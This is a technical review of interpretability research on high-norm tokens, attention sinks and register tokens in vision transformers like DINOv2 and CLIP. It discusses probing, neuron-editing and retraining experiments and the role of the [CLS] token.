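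This predicts the direction well, but it doesn't show that the tokens carry no information. The coefficient r₁·x and the smaller terms still depend on the input. The one-token assumption also leaves out attention from a background patch to the rest of the image, which is the process in question.

The weights also don't explain which patches become high-norm. Every patch passes through the same layers, but about 98% of them don't end up along u₁, so something in the input must determine which patches do. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) attributes the large norms in DINOv2 and CLIP (the model that OpenCLIP reproduces) to a small set of neurons that act on particular tokens.

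High-norm tokens separated by these angles could still differ in a good deal of content. Wang and colleagues report an average norm of 434.0 for high-norm tokens and 57.6 for normal ones. Two vectors of length 434 that are 5.5 degrees apart have a difference of length about 42, which is small compared with 434 but nearly three quarters of the average norm of a normal token.

At least part of this difference seems to come from the image. Two single high-norm tokens from one image are 3.1 degrees apart, while the averages of two images' high-norm tokens are 5.5 degrees apart. If the tokens varied only at random around one fixed direction, averaging would cancel some of the variation, and the averages would be no further apart than the single tokens. The difference might reflect something as simple as brightness, so it isn't evidence of class information on its own. Wang and colleagues didn't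 train a probe on these tokens, but Darcet and colleagues' probes show that they contain class information.

In *SINDER*, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2 on 30,000 images so that each high-norm token became more like a weighted average of its neighbours. To protect what the model had learned, they changed only the factors by which certain layers stretch their inputs. Accuracy on ImageNet fell slightly, from 86.53% to 86.29% with a linear classifier and from 83.53% to 83.51% with a nearest-neighbour classifier. On ADE20k, where the model must label every pixel, the score rose from 48.83 to 51.11.

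After fine-tuning, DINOv2 can classify images about as well with few or no high-norm patches, which weakens any claim that it needs them to store information. But fine-tuning changed the weights and may have moved the information elsewhere, for example into [CLS]. The experiment therefore can't show whether the original model used its high-norm tokens.

### Replacing activations and registers with their averages

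Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, also argued that the large values act as a constant, but they tested this by changing the model's internal values. They studied massive activations, which are single coordinates of a token's vector that are at least about a thousand times larger than the median coordinate. Most of their work concerns language models, but they also found massive activations in the large versions of CLIP and DINOv2. Fewer than four coordinates were affected in each model, and these were the same for every image, although the patches where they appeared varied. Averaged over 1,000 images, the values stayed close to constant.

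In CLIP, these activations first appear at layer 13. Sun and colleagues changed the two largest ones there and measured the model's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy significantly, while setting them to their average values made almost no difference. So the model relies on these two activations, but they can have the same values for every image, like a bias term.

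The test applies to only two of a patch token's 1,024 coordinates in this model, though. The others kept their original values, including any facts about the image that they held. The test is consistent with the probing results because a token can contain two huge constants and a thousand smaller numbers that differ between images.

Sun and colleagues tested registers more thoroughly, replacing all four vectors at the output of every layer with their averages over 10,000 training images.

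| DINOv2 with four registers | ImageNet accuracy, original | ImageNet accuracy, registers replaced by averages |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 81.9% | 81.7% |
| Base | 84.8% | 85.0% |
| Large | 86.3% | 86.2% |
| Giant | 87.0% | 87.0% |

Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. In the giant model, the massive activations appear only in the third register, which also receives most of the attention from [CLS] in the last layer. Sun and colleagues concluded that registers are learned biases and do not aggregate information about the image.

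This is the strongest single result supporting the view that registers act as a constant. It covers the whole vector at every layer, and the giant model loses no accuracy even though it attends heavily to its registers. This suggests that classifying ImageNet pictures doesn't require image-specific content in the registers, but they may still hold such content. The experiment leaves [CLS] and the ordinary patches intact, and Baxevanakis and colleagues found that a classifier that has these gains nothing from the registers, so the lost content may have been redundant.

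ImageNet may also hide the effect of losing this information, because the model has more sources from which to recover it than on the Aircraft dataset, where a normal patch is nearly useless. Sun and colleagues repeated the replacement on three sizes of masked autoencoder with one register, and accuracy stayed at 82.6%, 85.5% and 86.7%. This result adds little, because they found no massive activations in two of these models, and the models' training does less to encourage them to collect global information.

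These experiments also suggest why Baxevanakis and colleagues found patches in DINOv2-L that attract attention but have ordinary output norms. Sun and colleagues report that this model's massive activations appear in later layers and disappear by the last layer's output. Attention in the last layer uses that layer's input, so a patch can still have a huge norm when [CLS] attends to it and an ordinary norm in the output.

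### How vectors with almost the same direction can hold different information

Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, set out to explain how the probing and similarity results could both be right. They examined the giant DINOv2 with registers, just before the last layer. In every image, the same register had the largest norm, about ten times that of any other token. They compared this register's vectors from different images using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.9989, which would seem to confirm that the register is the same for every image.

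The individual coordinates suggest otherwise. A few of them are so large that they determine the cosine almost alone, and the remaining coordinates could vary freely without changing it much. A small example makes this clear. The vectors (1000, 10) and (1000, −10) have a cosine of

(1000·1000 − 10·10) / (1000² + 10²) = 999,900 / 1,000,100 ≈ 0.9998

The vectors (1000, 10) and (1000, −10) look even more alike than the registers, yet their second coordinates are opposites. If 10 stands for "aircraft" and −10 for "bird", we can identify the picture from the second coordinate. Subtracting the vectors' average, (1000, 0), leaves (0, 10) and (0, −10), which have a cosine of −1.

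A linear probe isn't affected by the large constant, because it can give the first coordinate a weight of zero or absorb the constant into its own bias term. Lappe and Giese point out that the methods of the two earlier studies differ in this respect. Darcet and colleagues used linear probes, which can ignore the dominant coordinates, while Wang and colleagues used angles, which depend mainly on those coordinates. Like a probe, an attention head can ignore some coordinates, through its key and value matrices.

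### Which part of layer normalisation shrinks the large coordinates

Lappe and Giese make a second argument. Before each attention step, DINOv2 applies layer normalisation, and their plots show that the register's huge coordinates are much smaller afterwards. They describe this as the layer norm scaling down the outlier dimensions. Layer normalisation consists of two operations, however, and only one of them can have the effect that the argument needs. For coordinate *k* of a vector x, the result is

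LN(x)ₖ = gₖ · (xₖ − μ)/σ + bₖ

where μ is the average of the vector's coordinates, σ is their standard deviation, and gₖ and bₖ are a scale and a shift that the model learns separately for each coordinate.

The fraction in the middle is the normalisation itself. It subtracts the same number from every coordinate and divides them all by the same number, so it can't make a huge coordinate smaller relative to the others. If we extend the earlier example to 1,536 coordinates, the width of the giant DINOv2, and set the added ones to zero, the standard deviation is about 25.5. Normalisation then turns 1000 into about 39 and ±10 into roughly ±0.4, so the first coordinate is still about a hundred times larger than the second. If the model has learned a scale of 0.01 for the first coordinate and 1 for the second, both end up at about 0.4 in size, and the vectors are now nearly at right angles in these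 two coordinates.

So if the huge coordinates shrink relative to the rest, the learned scale must be responsible. Normalisation alone would work against Lappe and Giese's argument, because the large coordinates inflate σ, and dividing by σ also shrinks the coordinates that may hold facts about the image. Sun and colleagues show that in the language models Llama-2 7B and Phi-2, normalisation leaves the massive activations dominant and pushes all other coordinates towards zero. As a result, two different tokens with massive activations become extremely similar.

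Figures from Wang and colleagues give a rough size for this effect in DINOv2. Before the learned scale is applied, normalisation brings every token to a length of about 39, the square root of 1,536. This divides a normal token with a norm of 57.6 by about 1.5, and a high-norm token with a norm of 434.0 by about 11. The difference of 42 between the high-norm tokens of two images therefore shrinks to less than 4. The image-specific part of a high-norm token would then be about a tenth as long as a whole normal token, unless the learned scale or the value matrix restores its relative weight.

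Lappe and Giese plot the coordinates only before and after the complete operation, so their figure doesn't separate the effect of the learned scale from that of the normalisation. They also don't report the cosine similarity between the vectors after layer normalisation, which would show directly how much of the similarity remains. The learned scales would be easy to check because they are stored parameters of a publicly available model.

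### From stored content to what attention passes on

The first part of Lappe and Giese's reply is enough to show that tokens with similar directions don't necessarily lack information, and it doesn't depend on layer normalisation. The probes provide evidence that high-norm patches do carry information, at least in DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III. In terms of the four claims about sinks, these patches combine a large component that is nearly constant across images with a smaller, input-specific one from which a probe can read the image's class.

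It is harder to say whether attention passes on the smaller component. Baxevanakis and colleagues found that in the last block of several models, the unusual tokens have shorter value vectors than their neighbours. In DINOv2-L, for example, the same patches have long keys and short values. These observations come from a handful of plotted images, but they agree with the no-op reading for those heads.

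Even this is ambiguous, as OpenCLIP shows. Darcet and colleagues noticed that its high-norm patches stand out in a layer's queries and keys but not in its values, and suggested that the value matrix maps the unusual part of these tokens to zero. If the matrix removes only the large constant, information about the image may still reach [CLS], and the head would in effect be doing what Lappe and Giese propose. If it also removes the smaller component that carries this information, none of it reaches [CLS] through that layer.

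Lappe and Giese also blocked attention to registers or to patches in the last layer, which tests more directly what [CLS] receives. However, their similarity measurements and blocking experiments both concern registers, which may differ from patches that the model has converted for the same purpose. Sun and colleagues replaced whole register vectors with averages, but they replaced only two coordinates of CLIP's patches. The whole-vector test is still missing for high-norm patches.

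## Retraining and editing experiments with register tokens

If a vision transformer turns background patches into high-norm tokens to store intermediate results, it should stop when given spare tokens for storage. Darcet and colleagues tested this prediction by training models with register tokens. The model adds each register to the sequence just after turning the patches into vectors. A register starts as a learned vector that is the same for every image and takes part in attention like any other token, but the model discards its output at the end. Any information a register holds about the image must therefore have come through attention.

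Register tokens have a precedent in language models. *Memory Transformer* (Burtsev and colleagues, 2020) added memory tokens to the input of a translation model, and its translations improved. Darcet and colleagues see their own contribution as showing that vision transformers already use some image tokens as such a memory, so registers only move it to separate tokens.

### Training with spare tokens

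Darcet and colleagues trained base-size DeiT-III and OpenCLIP models and a large DINOv2, each with and without four registers. With registers, the high-norm patches disappeared from all three. The table gives the scores without and with registers. ADE20k measures how well a simple classifier on the patch outputs labels every pixel, and NYUd measures the error in estimating depth (lower is better). The last column shows how often LOST correctly finds an object in the VOC 2007 photographs.

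| Model | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20k | NYUd depth error | LOST on VOC 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 84.7 → 84.7 | 38.9 → 39.1 | 0.511 → 0.512 | 11.7 → 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2 → 78.1 | 26.6 → 26.7 | 0.702 → 0.661 | 38.8 → 37.1 |
| DINOv2 | 84.3 → 84.8 | 46.6 → 47.9 | 0.378 → 0.366 | 35.3 → 55.4 |

The gains are largest in LOST, which depends directly on each patch describing its own part of the image. OpenCLIP is the exception, probably because LOST used OpenCLIP's value vectors, where the high-norm patches don't stand out even without registers. DINOv2 with registers still scores below the original DINO's 61.9.

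Adding registers changes ImageNet classification accuracy so little that the differences could be chance variation between training runs. The patches that the model no longer overwrites become more useful for tasks that depend on location. Both results are what one would expect if registers do a job that the high-norm patches did before.

Darcet and colleagues also trained DINOv2 with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 registers. One register removed the visible spots from the attention maps and brought most of the benefit on ADE20k and NYUd. ImageNet accuracy kept improving with more registers, so the extra ones may do more than absorb large norms, although these gains are small too.

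Probes on the Aircraft dataset suggest that the register takes over both the high norm and the information of the high-norm patches. In a DINOv2 without registers, a probe identified the aircraft from a high-norm patch 73.3% of the time and from a normal patch 15.5% of the time. In a model with one register, accuracy was 71.1% from the register and 14.5% from a normal patch. Accuracy from [CLS] was 84.6% without the register and 85.2% with it.

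### The neurons that create high-norm patches

Retraining a large model takes a lot of compute, so Jiang and colleagues looked for a way to move the high norms in one that was already trained. To find where the norms come from, they first recorded the largest patch norm after each attention step and each feed-forward network on 1,000 ImageNet images. In the base-size OpenCLIP, this norm jumps at the feed-forward network of layer 6, and [CLS] starts to attend heavily to single patches soon afterwards. In the large DINOv2, the jump comes at layer 17.

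Each of the thousands of neurons in a feed-forward network computes one number for a token, called its activation, and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number to the token's residual stream. Jiang and colleagues compared these activations at the patch with the highest norm and at a random ordinary patch. Fewer than 10 neurons in layer 6 of OpenCLIP were consistently very active at the highest-norm patch, and the ones they plotted were also active at all the other high-norm patches in the same image.

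This led to a simple search procedure:

1. For each image, find the patches whose norm exceeds a threshold.
2. Average every neuron's activation over those patches and over all images, in the layers up to the point where the high norms appear.
3. Keep the neurons with the highest averages, 10 for OpenCLIP and 45 for DINOv2.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether the neurons they call register neurons cause the high norms. They took each neuron's largest activation in an image, copied it to a patch of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The chosen patch acquired the high norm and the attention from [CLS], and the original high-norm patches became ordinary. They also arranged the high-norm patches in the shape of a heart.

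Random neurons didn't have this effect, even when Jiang and colleagues gave them the same large activations. The effect therefore depends on the direction of the vector that a register neuron adds. These vectors have unusually large entries at a few coordinates, which fits the massive activations that Sun and colleagues found at fixed coordinates.

The same edit shows that becoming a high-norm token erases a patch's own content. CLIP often misclassifies an object that has another word written on it. On about 1,000 such photographs, the written word misled the model 50.5% of the time. When Jiang and colleagues moved the high norms onto the patches that contained the writing, the rate fell to 7.5%, about the same as when they painted over the writing in the photographs (7.6%). Probes had already found less local information in high-norm patches, but they couldn't show that the high norm caused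 the loss.

### Moving the high norms to an untrained token

Jiang and colleagues then added one token to the input, a vector of zeros, and moved the register neurons' activations to it. They call it a test-time register because it requires no training. In the large DINOv2, the results are close to those of a separate model that Meta trained with four registers.

| Large DINOv2 | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20k | NYUd depth error | LOST on VOC 2007 |
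|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.3 | 48.2 | 0.387 | 32.2 |
| With trained registers | 86.7 | 49.1 | 0.382 | 56.2 |
| With a test-time register | 86.3 | 49.1 | 0.378 | 53.8 |

The test-time register reproduces nearly all of the improvement in LOST, so most of that improvement comes from clearing the patches rather than from anything the model learns by training with registers. The edit changes little in OpenCLIP, as in Darcet and colleagues' training runs. OpenCLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, where it matches images to class names without further training, stays at 71.3%.

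Jiang and colleagues also trained probes to predict the ImageNet class from single tokens of the large DINOv2. Accuracy was 84.5% from both the test-time register and a high-norm patch in the unedited model, 83.1% from a trained register, 85.6% from [CLS] and 73.3% from a patch at the centre of the image. The high-norm patch was only about one point behind [CLS], compared with 17 points in Darcet and colleagues' ImageNet probes. That earlier gap may reflect the probing procedure or the larger model more than a real lack of class information.

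A vector of zeros contains nothing about the image, so the token must have picked up the class information as it passed through the model. Initializing the token with random numbers or the average patch instead barely changed the probe's accuracy. But we don't know whether the high norm helps the token pick up this information, because any extra token could pick up some of it over 24 layers of attention. Probing an added token without the transplanted activations would show whether the high norm helps.

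Another experiment tested whether a language model needs what the high-norm patches contain. LLaVA-Llama-3-8B answers questions about pictures by passing the patch outputs of a CLIP model to a language model. Jiang and colleagues moved CLIP's high norms to a test-time register and didn't pass that register to the language model. The average score over eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2, and no score changed by more than 0.8 points. So the language model either didn't use the global information in the high-norm patches or could get it from the other patches.

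### Replacing the register with a constant

The model evidently depends on a high-norm token somewhere, because moving the high norms leaves its performance intact while removing them lowers it. When Jiang and colleagues set the register neurons of the base-size OpenCLIP to zero without moving their activations elsewhere, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 71.3% to 55.6%.

They then kept the neurons at zero and gave every attention head a fixed extra key k′ and value v′. These were the average key and value of the test-time register over 1,000 images. The head's output for token *i* becomes

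oᵢ = (Σⱼ exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) vⱼ + exp(qᵢ·k′ / √d) v′) / (Σⱼ exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) + exp(qᵢ·k′ / √d))

The attention weight on the extra position still depends on the query qᵢ, but k′ and v′ are the same for every image. Accuracy returned to 71.3%.

This is the paper's most informative result about what sinks carry. Relocation alone shows only that the model uses such a slot, since it would succeed equally well if the slot held the same constant for every image. With k′ and v′, the slot does hold a constant, and the model's performance on this task does not drop. Jiang and colleagues conclude, in agreement with Sun and colleagues, that registers work mainly as attention biases.

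The experiment also comes close to the missing whole-vector test for high-norm patches, because it uses a model trained without registers and replaces everything that other tokens receive from the slot, not just two coordinates. But the patches that would have become high-norm tokens remain in the sequence as ordinary patches, and [CLS] can still use them. The result also comes from only one model and one task, and ImageNet classes may be easy to recognise from the remaining tokens.

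The experiment also does not show whether the recovery comes from the fixed key k′, which draws attention away from the patches, or the fixed value v′, which adds the same vector each time. Setting v′ to zero while keeping k′ would separate the two effects. If accuracy stayed at 71.3%, the slot would matter only for the attention it takes from other tokens.

Trained registers may do more than hold a constant. Jiang and colleagues merged the four registers of the large DINOv2 into one by keeping the largest of the four values, by magnitude, at each coordinate. In the last layer, the merged register's contribution to the other tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.834 with that of the original four. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the registers' main role is to hold large activations. But that similarity corresponds to an angle of about 33 degrees, and two vectors of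 equal length at that angle differ by more than half their length, which leaves considerable room for other functions.

### Registers in image generators without high-norm patches

The hypothesis that registers relieve overloaded patches implies that a model without high-norm patches shouldn't need them. In *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers*, Starodubcev, Sudakov and colleagues (2026) found that registers helped diffusion transformers that had no high-norm patches. A diffusion transformer generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Some work directly on pixels, others on a compressed version of the image (latent space).

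Starodubcev and colleagues trained diffusion transformers on ImageNet and found no high-norm patches in any of them. They attribute this to the training objective, which requires a correct output from every patch and so leaves none free for other uses. When they added 32 registers, some developed very high norms. Most of the growth in norm came from the feed-forward networks, as in OpenCLIP and DINOv2.

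The registers also improved the generated images. The table shows the FID of pixel-space models after 600 passes through the training data. FID measures the distance between the statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better. In the last column, the extra tokens are copies of the vector that represents the requested class.

| Model size | No extra tokens | With registers | With class tokens |
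|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4.80 | 3.80 | 3.71 |
| Large | 2.80 | 2.47 | 2.47 |
| Huge | 2.35 | 2.02 | 1.90 |

Earlier work introduced the class tokens to give the model more information about the class. But registers without any class information provide most of the same gain, so the benefit seems to come largely from having additional tokens. Some class tokens also develop high norms, as do some text tokens in large text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5. These models apparently use whatever tokens the training objective doesn't constrain.

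Starodubcev and colleagues tested what the registers contain by training linear probes to predict the image's class from each register after the fifth of 12 layers. Accuracy was about 90% for some registers, about 40% for others and only about 2% for others. The registers with the highest norms gave the lowest accuracy, and their attention maps showed no recognisable pattern. Registers with moderate norms attended to particular parts of the scene. In a picture of a bird, for example, one attended to the jungle behind the bird and another to its beak.

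A high norm and a rich description of the image don't always occur in the same token. In DINOv2 without registers, the same patches have both, but in the diffusion models they seem to occur in different registers. A study that examined only the highest-norm register would wrongly conclude that registers hold no information about the image.

The 90% figure needs some caution because these models generate images of a requested class, and the paper doesn't state whether the researchers withheld the class label during probing. If they didn't, a register could score well by copying the label instead of summarising the image. Copying the label would not explain the attention to different parts of the scene, but the evidence for that attention comes from a few plotted examples.

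The effect of registers depends on the layer where they enter, which is indirect evidence that their content matters. In the base-size model, adding registers at the fifth layer lowered FID after 120 passes from 11.1 to 6.45, while adding them at the first layer raised it slightly, to 11.9. Starodubcev and colleagues found that many of these early registers held little information about the class, although their norms were not high. They suggest that the first layers contain nothing meaningful for a register to collect, and that the uninformative registers then disturb later layers. Registers added at the first layer should still have been available to absorb surplus attention in later layers, so that role alone can't explain the improvement in the images. But registers in the first layers also change the whole course of training, which may have caused the harm.

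Registers don't help every diffusion transformer. They improved the base-size FID only from 10.40 to 9.40 in models that work on the latent space of an ordinary image compressor, and worsened it from 6.58 to 7.48 in models that generate DINOv2 features instead of pixels. Starodubcev and colleagues point out that pixel-space models have the noisiest patch vectors and that registers smooth these vectors in the early, noisy steps of generation, but they acknowledge that this isn't a full explanation.

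### Colour, lighting and other scene properties in registers

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation*, proposed that registers describe smooth properties of a whole scene, such as its colour tone, lighting and rough layout. They took test-time registers from OpenCLIP and DINOv2 for 1,000 ImageNet images, treated the coordinates of each vector as a signal and measured how much of its energy lay in low frequencies. Registers had a higher share of low-frequency energy than [CLS] or the average patch.

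This is weak evidence for their hypothesis, because a vector whose coordinates vary smoothly does not necessarily describe a smooth image. Hong and colleagues report that their measure correlates only moderately with low-frequency energy in the pixels.

They also inserted tokens built from register activity into an image generator without changing its weights. FID on 5,000 images improved from 20.5 to 20.1, and a score for how well the images match their text descriptions rose from 3.6 to 3.9. These gains are small, and they don't by themselves show that image-specific content is responsible, since a well-chosen constant token might also help.

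Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, tested the content of trained registers more directly. They kept DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 fixed and trained a decoder network to reconstruct the picture from their output. One version of the decoder received all the patches, and the other also received the four registers. On 50,000 ImageNet pictures, adding the registers lowered the squared pixel error by 3.3% for DINOv2 and 3.0% for DINOv3. The error was lower in all three training runs of each decoder.

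A linear probe on all the DINOv2 patches explained 57.3% of the variation in average colour between pictures, and adding the registers raised this to 66.3%. The registers didn't improve the prediction of finer detail, and registers taken from other pictures gave no benefit. A decoder given only the four registers recovered some of a scene's colour and texture but lost most of its objects and layout.

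To find out how the decoder uses the registers, Drexlin and colleagues changed them while leaving the patches alone. In one test, they made a version of each picture with warmer, more saturated colours, then gave the decoder the original's patches with the altered version's registers. The average colour of the reconstruction moved about half as far as the alteration had moved the picture's. In another test, they gradually replaced one picture's registers with those of an unrelated scene, and the brightness of the reconstruction shifted towards that scene in 19 of 20 cases.

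They also replaced the registers with their average over the training set. The table shows the squared pixel error, multiplied by 1,000 and split into the error in average colour and the remaining error. The predicted registers come from a small network that Drexlin and colleagues trained to compute registers from patches.

| Registers given to the DINOv2 decoder | Error in average colour | Remaining error | Total |
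|---|---|---|---|
| The picture's own | 0.57 | 12.77 | 13.34 |
| Predicted from the picture's patches | 1.64 | 13.01 | 14.65 |
| Average over the training set | 4.51 | 13.54 | 18.05 |
| Predicted from another picture's patches | 6.25 | 13.87 | 20.12 |

Replacing a picture's own registers with the average registers makes the error in average colour eight times larger. If the registers were the same for every picture, this replacement would change nothing, so they must contain something specific to each picture.

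Most of this content is redundant, however, because the patches also contain most of the colour information. Drexlin and colleagues' figures imply a total error of about 13.8 for the decoder trained without registers, much less than the 18.05 with average registers. A decoder trained with registers learns to take colour information from the registers, so it makes large errors when they no longer match the picture.

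These results are compatible with those of Sun and colleagues, who replaced DINOv2's registers with their averages and saw almost no change in ImageNet accuracy. Average colour and lighting do little to distinguish a terrier from a spaniel. Drexlin and colleagues similarly describe registers as perhaps dispensable for classification but not in general. They also suggest that registers help classification by absorbing background information that would otherwise clutter [CLS] and the patches. This is more speculative, because attention copies information from one token to another without removing it from the source.

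The decoder is also a separate network, trained to extract whatever helps it reconstruct the image. Its success is good evidence that DINOv2's registers hold image-specific content, but DINOv2's own attention heads may use only the part that is the same for every image.

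## Attention-blocking tests of what the [CLS] token reads

The [CLS] token is the best place to test whether a vision transformer uses its registers, because the final-layer state of [CLS] is the model's summary of the image. If removing the registers' contribution changes what [CLS] receives, the registers were supplying something. Lappe and Giese ran this test on DINOv2. But [CLS] is itself an attention sink in some layers, so evidence about one of its roles is easy to mistake for evidence about the other.

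### [CLS] as reader and as sink

[CLS] reads from other tokens, each of which contributes A_cls,ⱼ vⱼ to its update. It also acts as a sink, supplying its value vector to the other tokens, each of which receives Aᵢ,cls v_cls. These roles depend on different attention weights, so a head can use [CLS] for one without using it for the other. The short value vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues measured for [CLS] in BERT, for example, concern only its role as a sink.

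[CLS] enters the first layer as a learned vector that is the same for every input, so its value vectors in that layer are the same too. A token that attends to [CLS] there can receive a constant or almost nothing, but no information about the input. From the second layer on, [CLS] can pass on information it received from other tokens in earlier layers.

The [CLS] token in vision transformers comes from language models. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the standard vision transformer, reports that averaging the patches works about as well as using [CLS], given a suitable learning rate. So the model doesn't need a special token to combine its patches.

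### How [CLS] becomes the summary of an image

*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) compares the length of each token's vector with the length of what each layer adds to it. [CLS] stays almost the same in the first few layers, then changes rapidly in later ones, mostly through their feed-forward networks, whereas patches change most in the early layers. Feed-forward networks don't move information between tokens, so their changes to [CLS] must rework what it has already collected through attention.

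Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, tracked at which layers information about an image's class appears. They applied the model's final classifier to tokens from earlier layers, which requires no trained probe, and recorded how highly it ranked the correct class. The average rank improved with depth for both [CLS] and patch tokens in every model they studied.

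Vilas and colleagues also tested whether patches get their class information from [CLS]. In the last layer of a base-size model, the classifier ranked the correct class first for 60.73% of patches. Removing the attention between patches and [CLS] didn't change this share, but setting the attention weights between different patches to zero reduced it to 0.12%, close to the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes. The patches thus build up class information by exchanging it with each other and don't need [CLS] as an intermediary. They may still use [CLS] for something that this measure doesn't detect.

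Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2021), in *Going deeper with Image Transformers*, went further and removed [CLS] from the early layers. They argued that the usual design trains the same weights for two conflicting purposes, guiding attention between patches and summarising the patches for the classifier. In their model, CaiT, the patches first pass through ordinary layers without [CLS]. The model then adds [CLS] and applies a few "class-attention" layers, in which [CLS] attends to itself and the patches while the patches stay fixed. No patch attends to [CLS], so it cannot be an attention sink for them.

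The table shows ImageNet accuracy for variants of a small model.

| Design | Layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| [CLS] from the start | 12 | 79.9% |
| [CLS] added at layer 2, 4 or 8 | 12 | 80.0% |
| [CLS] added at layer 10 | 12 | 80.5% |
| No [CLS], average of the patches | 12 | 80.3% |
| Class attention in the last three layers | 9 + 3 | 79.6% |
| Class attention in the last two layers | 10 + 2 | 80.3% |
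| Class attention after all ordinary layers | 12 + 2 | 80.8% |

These differences are small, and the last model has two extra layers. Only the model with three class-attention layers scored below the original, and it leaves the patches just nine layers to exchange information. Adding [CLS] later to the ordinary design never lowered accuracy, so this model doesn't need [CLS] in its early layers as a reader or as a sink. Touvron and colleagues did not check whether patches became sinks in the layers without [CLS].

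### [CLS] in BERT

The evidence from BERT seems contradictory at first. Gao and Callan (2021), in *Condenser*, described its [CLS] as dormant in many of the middle layers. They based this on Clark and colleagues' attention maps, in which [CLS] attends much as ordinary words do in most middle layers and receives little attention from them. Only in the last layer does it attend broadly to the whole text. (Guo and colleagues use "dormant" differently, for heads that add almost nothing.)

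Linear probes, however, find information in [CLS] early on. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) tests whether a probe on a single token can identify which of four patterns a sentence follows. One pattern, as in "she gave him a book", has a giver, a recipient and a gift. At layer 1, the [CLS] probe's accuracy is near chance (25%). From layer 2 on, it is above 90%, and often above 95%.

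These findings are compatible. A token that attends like an ordinary word still gathers information from its context, and the residual stream keeps that information available through the middle layers. Choosing between four sentence patterns is also much easier than summarising a passage. The sudden jump calls for some caution, though, because even the probe on the verb is near chance at layer 1, when a verb such as "gave" should indicate the pattern.

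Gao and Callan studied search engines that represent each passage by its [CLS] vector. They continued BERT's training with an extra module that had to fill in missing words. The module received the word vectors from layer 6 but the [CLS] vector from layer 12, so it could get information computed in layers 7 to 12 only through [CLS]. They then trained this new model and ordinary BERT for search on 1,000 questions. The new model placed a passage with the answer among its top 20 results for 72.7% of test questions, compared with 66.6% for ordinary BERT. With the full training set, the scores were 80.1% and 78.4%. This suggests that [CLS] in ordinary BERT gathers less information than it could, but it doesn't show that [CLS] carries none.

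### The handoff from [CLS] to patches

In vision transformers, other tokens attend to [CLS] most in the early layers, where it carries the least information. Fesser and colleagues recorded which token received the most attention in each layer for many images. In DINOv2-L, DINOv2-G and OpenCLIP-L, it was usually [CLS] in the early layers and usually a patch in the later ones. They found the same shift in a giant EVA model and, less clearly, in OpenAI's large CLIP model.

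The role of [CLS] as a summary in late layers can't explain this early attention. In the first layer, [CLS] has no information about the image to pass on, and it changes little in the next few layers. The early [CLS] sink must therefore start as a no-op or a constant contribution. Value norms suggest that a no-op is more likely. In DINOv2-G, Fesser and colleagues found a group of sinks, mostly in early to middle layers, whose value vectors were less than a fifth as long as those of other tokens. [CLS] is the main sink in those layers, although the paper doesn't report its value norms separately.

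In early layers, heads have few good places other than [CLS] to send surplus attention. Every patch token still encodes its own part of the image, so a head that sent surplus attention to a patch would copy some of that content into other tokens. [CLS] has the same key for every image in the first layer, so training can easily make it a fixed destination. Registers work just as well when the model has them. In DINOv2-G with four registers, they receive nearly all of the sink attention in every layer, including the early layers where [CLS] would otherwise receive it.

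The reason for the handoff is less certain. The high-norm patches that could take over from [CLS] appear only partway through the network, at about the depth where the handoff happens. [CLS] may also become less suitable as it accumulates information about the image, because its value vectors would then add that information to every token that attends to it. A value matrix could learn to suppress this, but the same matrix also has to process the patches. This explanation is close to Touvron and colleagues' argument about conflicting jobs, but nobody has tested whether it accounts for the handoff.

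### Blocking patches or registers in the last layer

Lappe and Giese studied what [CLS] reads in four sizes of DINOv2 with registers: small, base, large and giant, ranging from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters. They first measured how [CLS] divides its attention in the last layer, using photographs from the COCO dataset. [CLS] attends mostly to the patches in the small and base models, and more to the registers in the large and giant models. In the giant model, the division also varies widely between images, and for some images [CLS] gives the patches almost no attention.

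Since the registers could have short value vectors or repeat what the patches supply, Lappe and Giese split the output of the attention step into two parts:

o_cls = Σ_patches Aⱼ vⱼ + Σ_registers Aⱼ vⱼ

They set the weights on one group to zero and kept the contribution of the other. They don't mention rescaling the remaining weights, so the test shows what the registers add, but not whether the model needs them to keep attention away from patches.

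To compare each part with the full output, they used linear centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let X be a table with one row for each of n images, containing the full outputs, and let Y be the same table for one of the parts. After subtracting the average row from each table,

CKA(X, Y) = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) / √( tr(XXᵀXXᵀ) · tr(YYᵀYYᵀ) )

XXᵀ is an n × n matrix of the similarity between each pair of images according to X, and the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. CKA is 1 if both outputs arrange the images in the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 if the arrangements have nothing in common.

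An invented example with four images and two coordinates shows how the measure behaves.

| Image | From patches | From registers | Full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 3) | (1, 3) |
| B | (−1, 0) | (0, 3) | (−1, 3) |
| C | (1, 0) | (0, −3) | (1, −3) |
| D | (−1, 0) | (0, −3) | (−1, −3) |

Here the CKA with the full output is 0.99 for the registers and 0.11 for the patches, because the registers account for most of the differences between images. If the registers supplied (0, 3) for all four images, subtracting the average would remove their contribution, and the patches' CKA would be 1.

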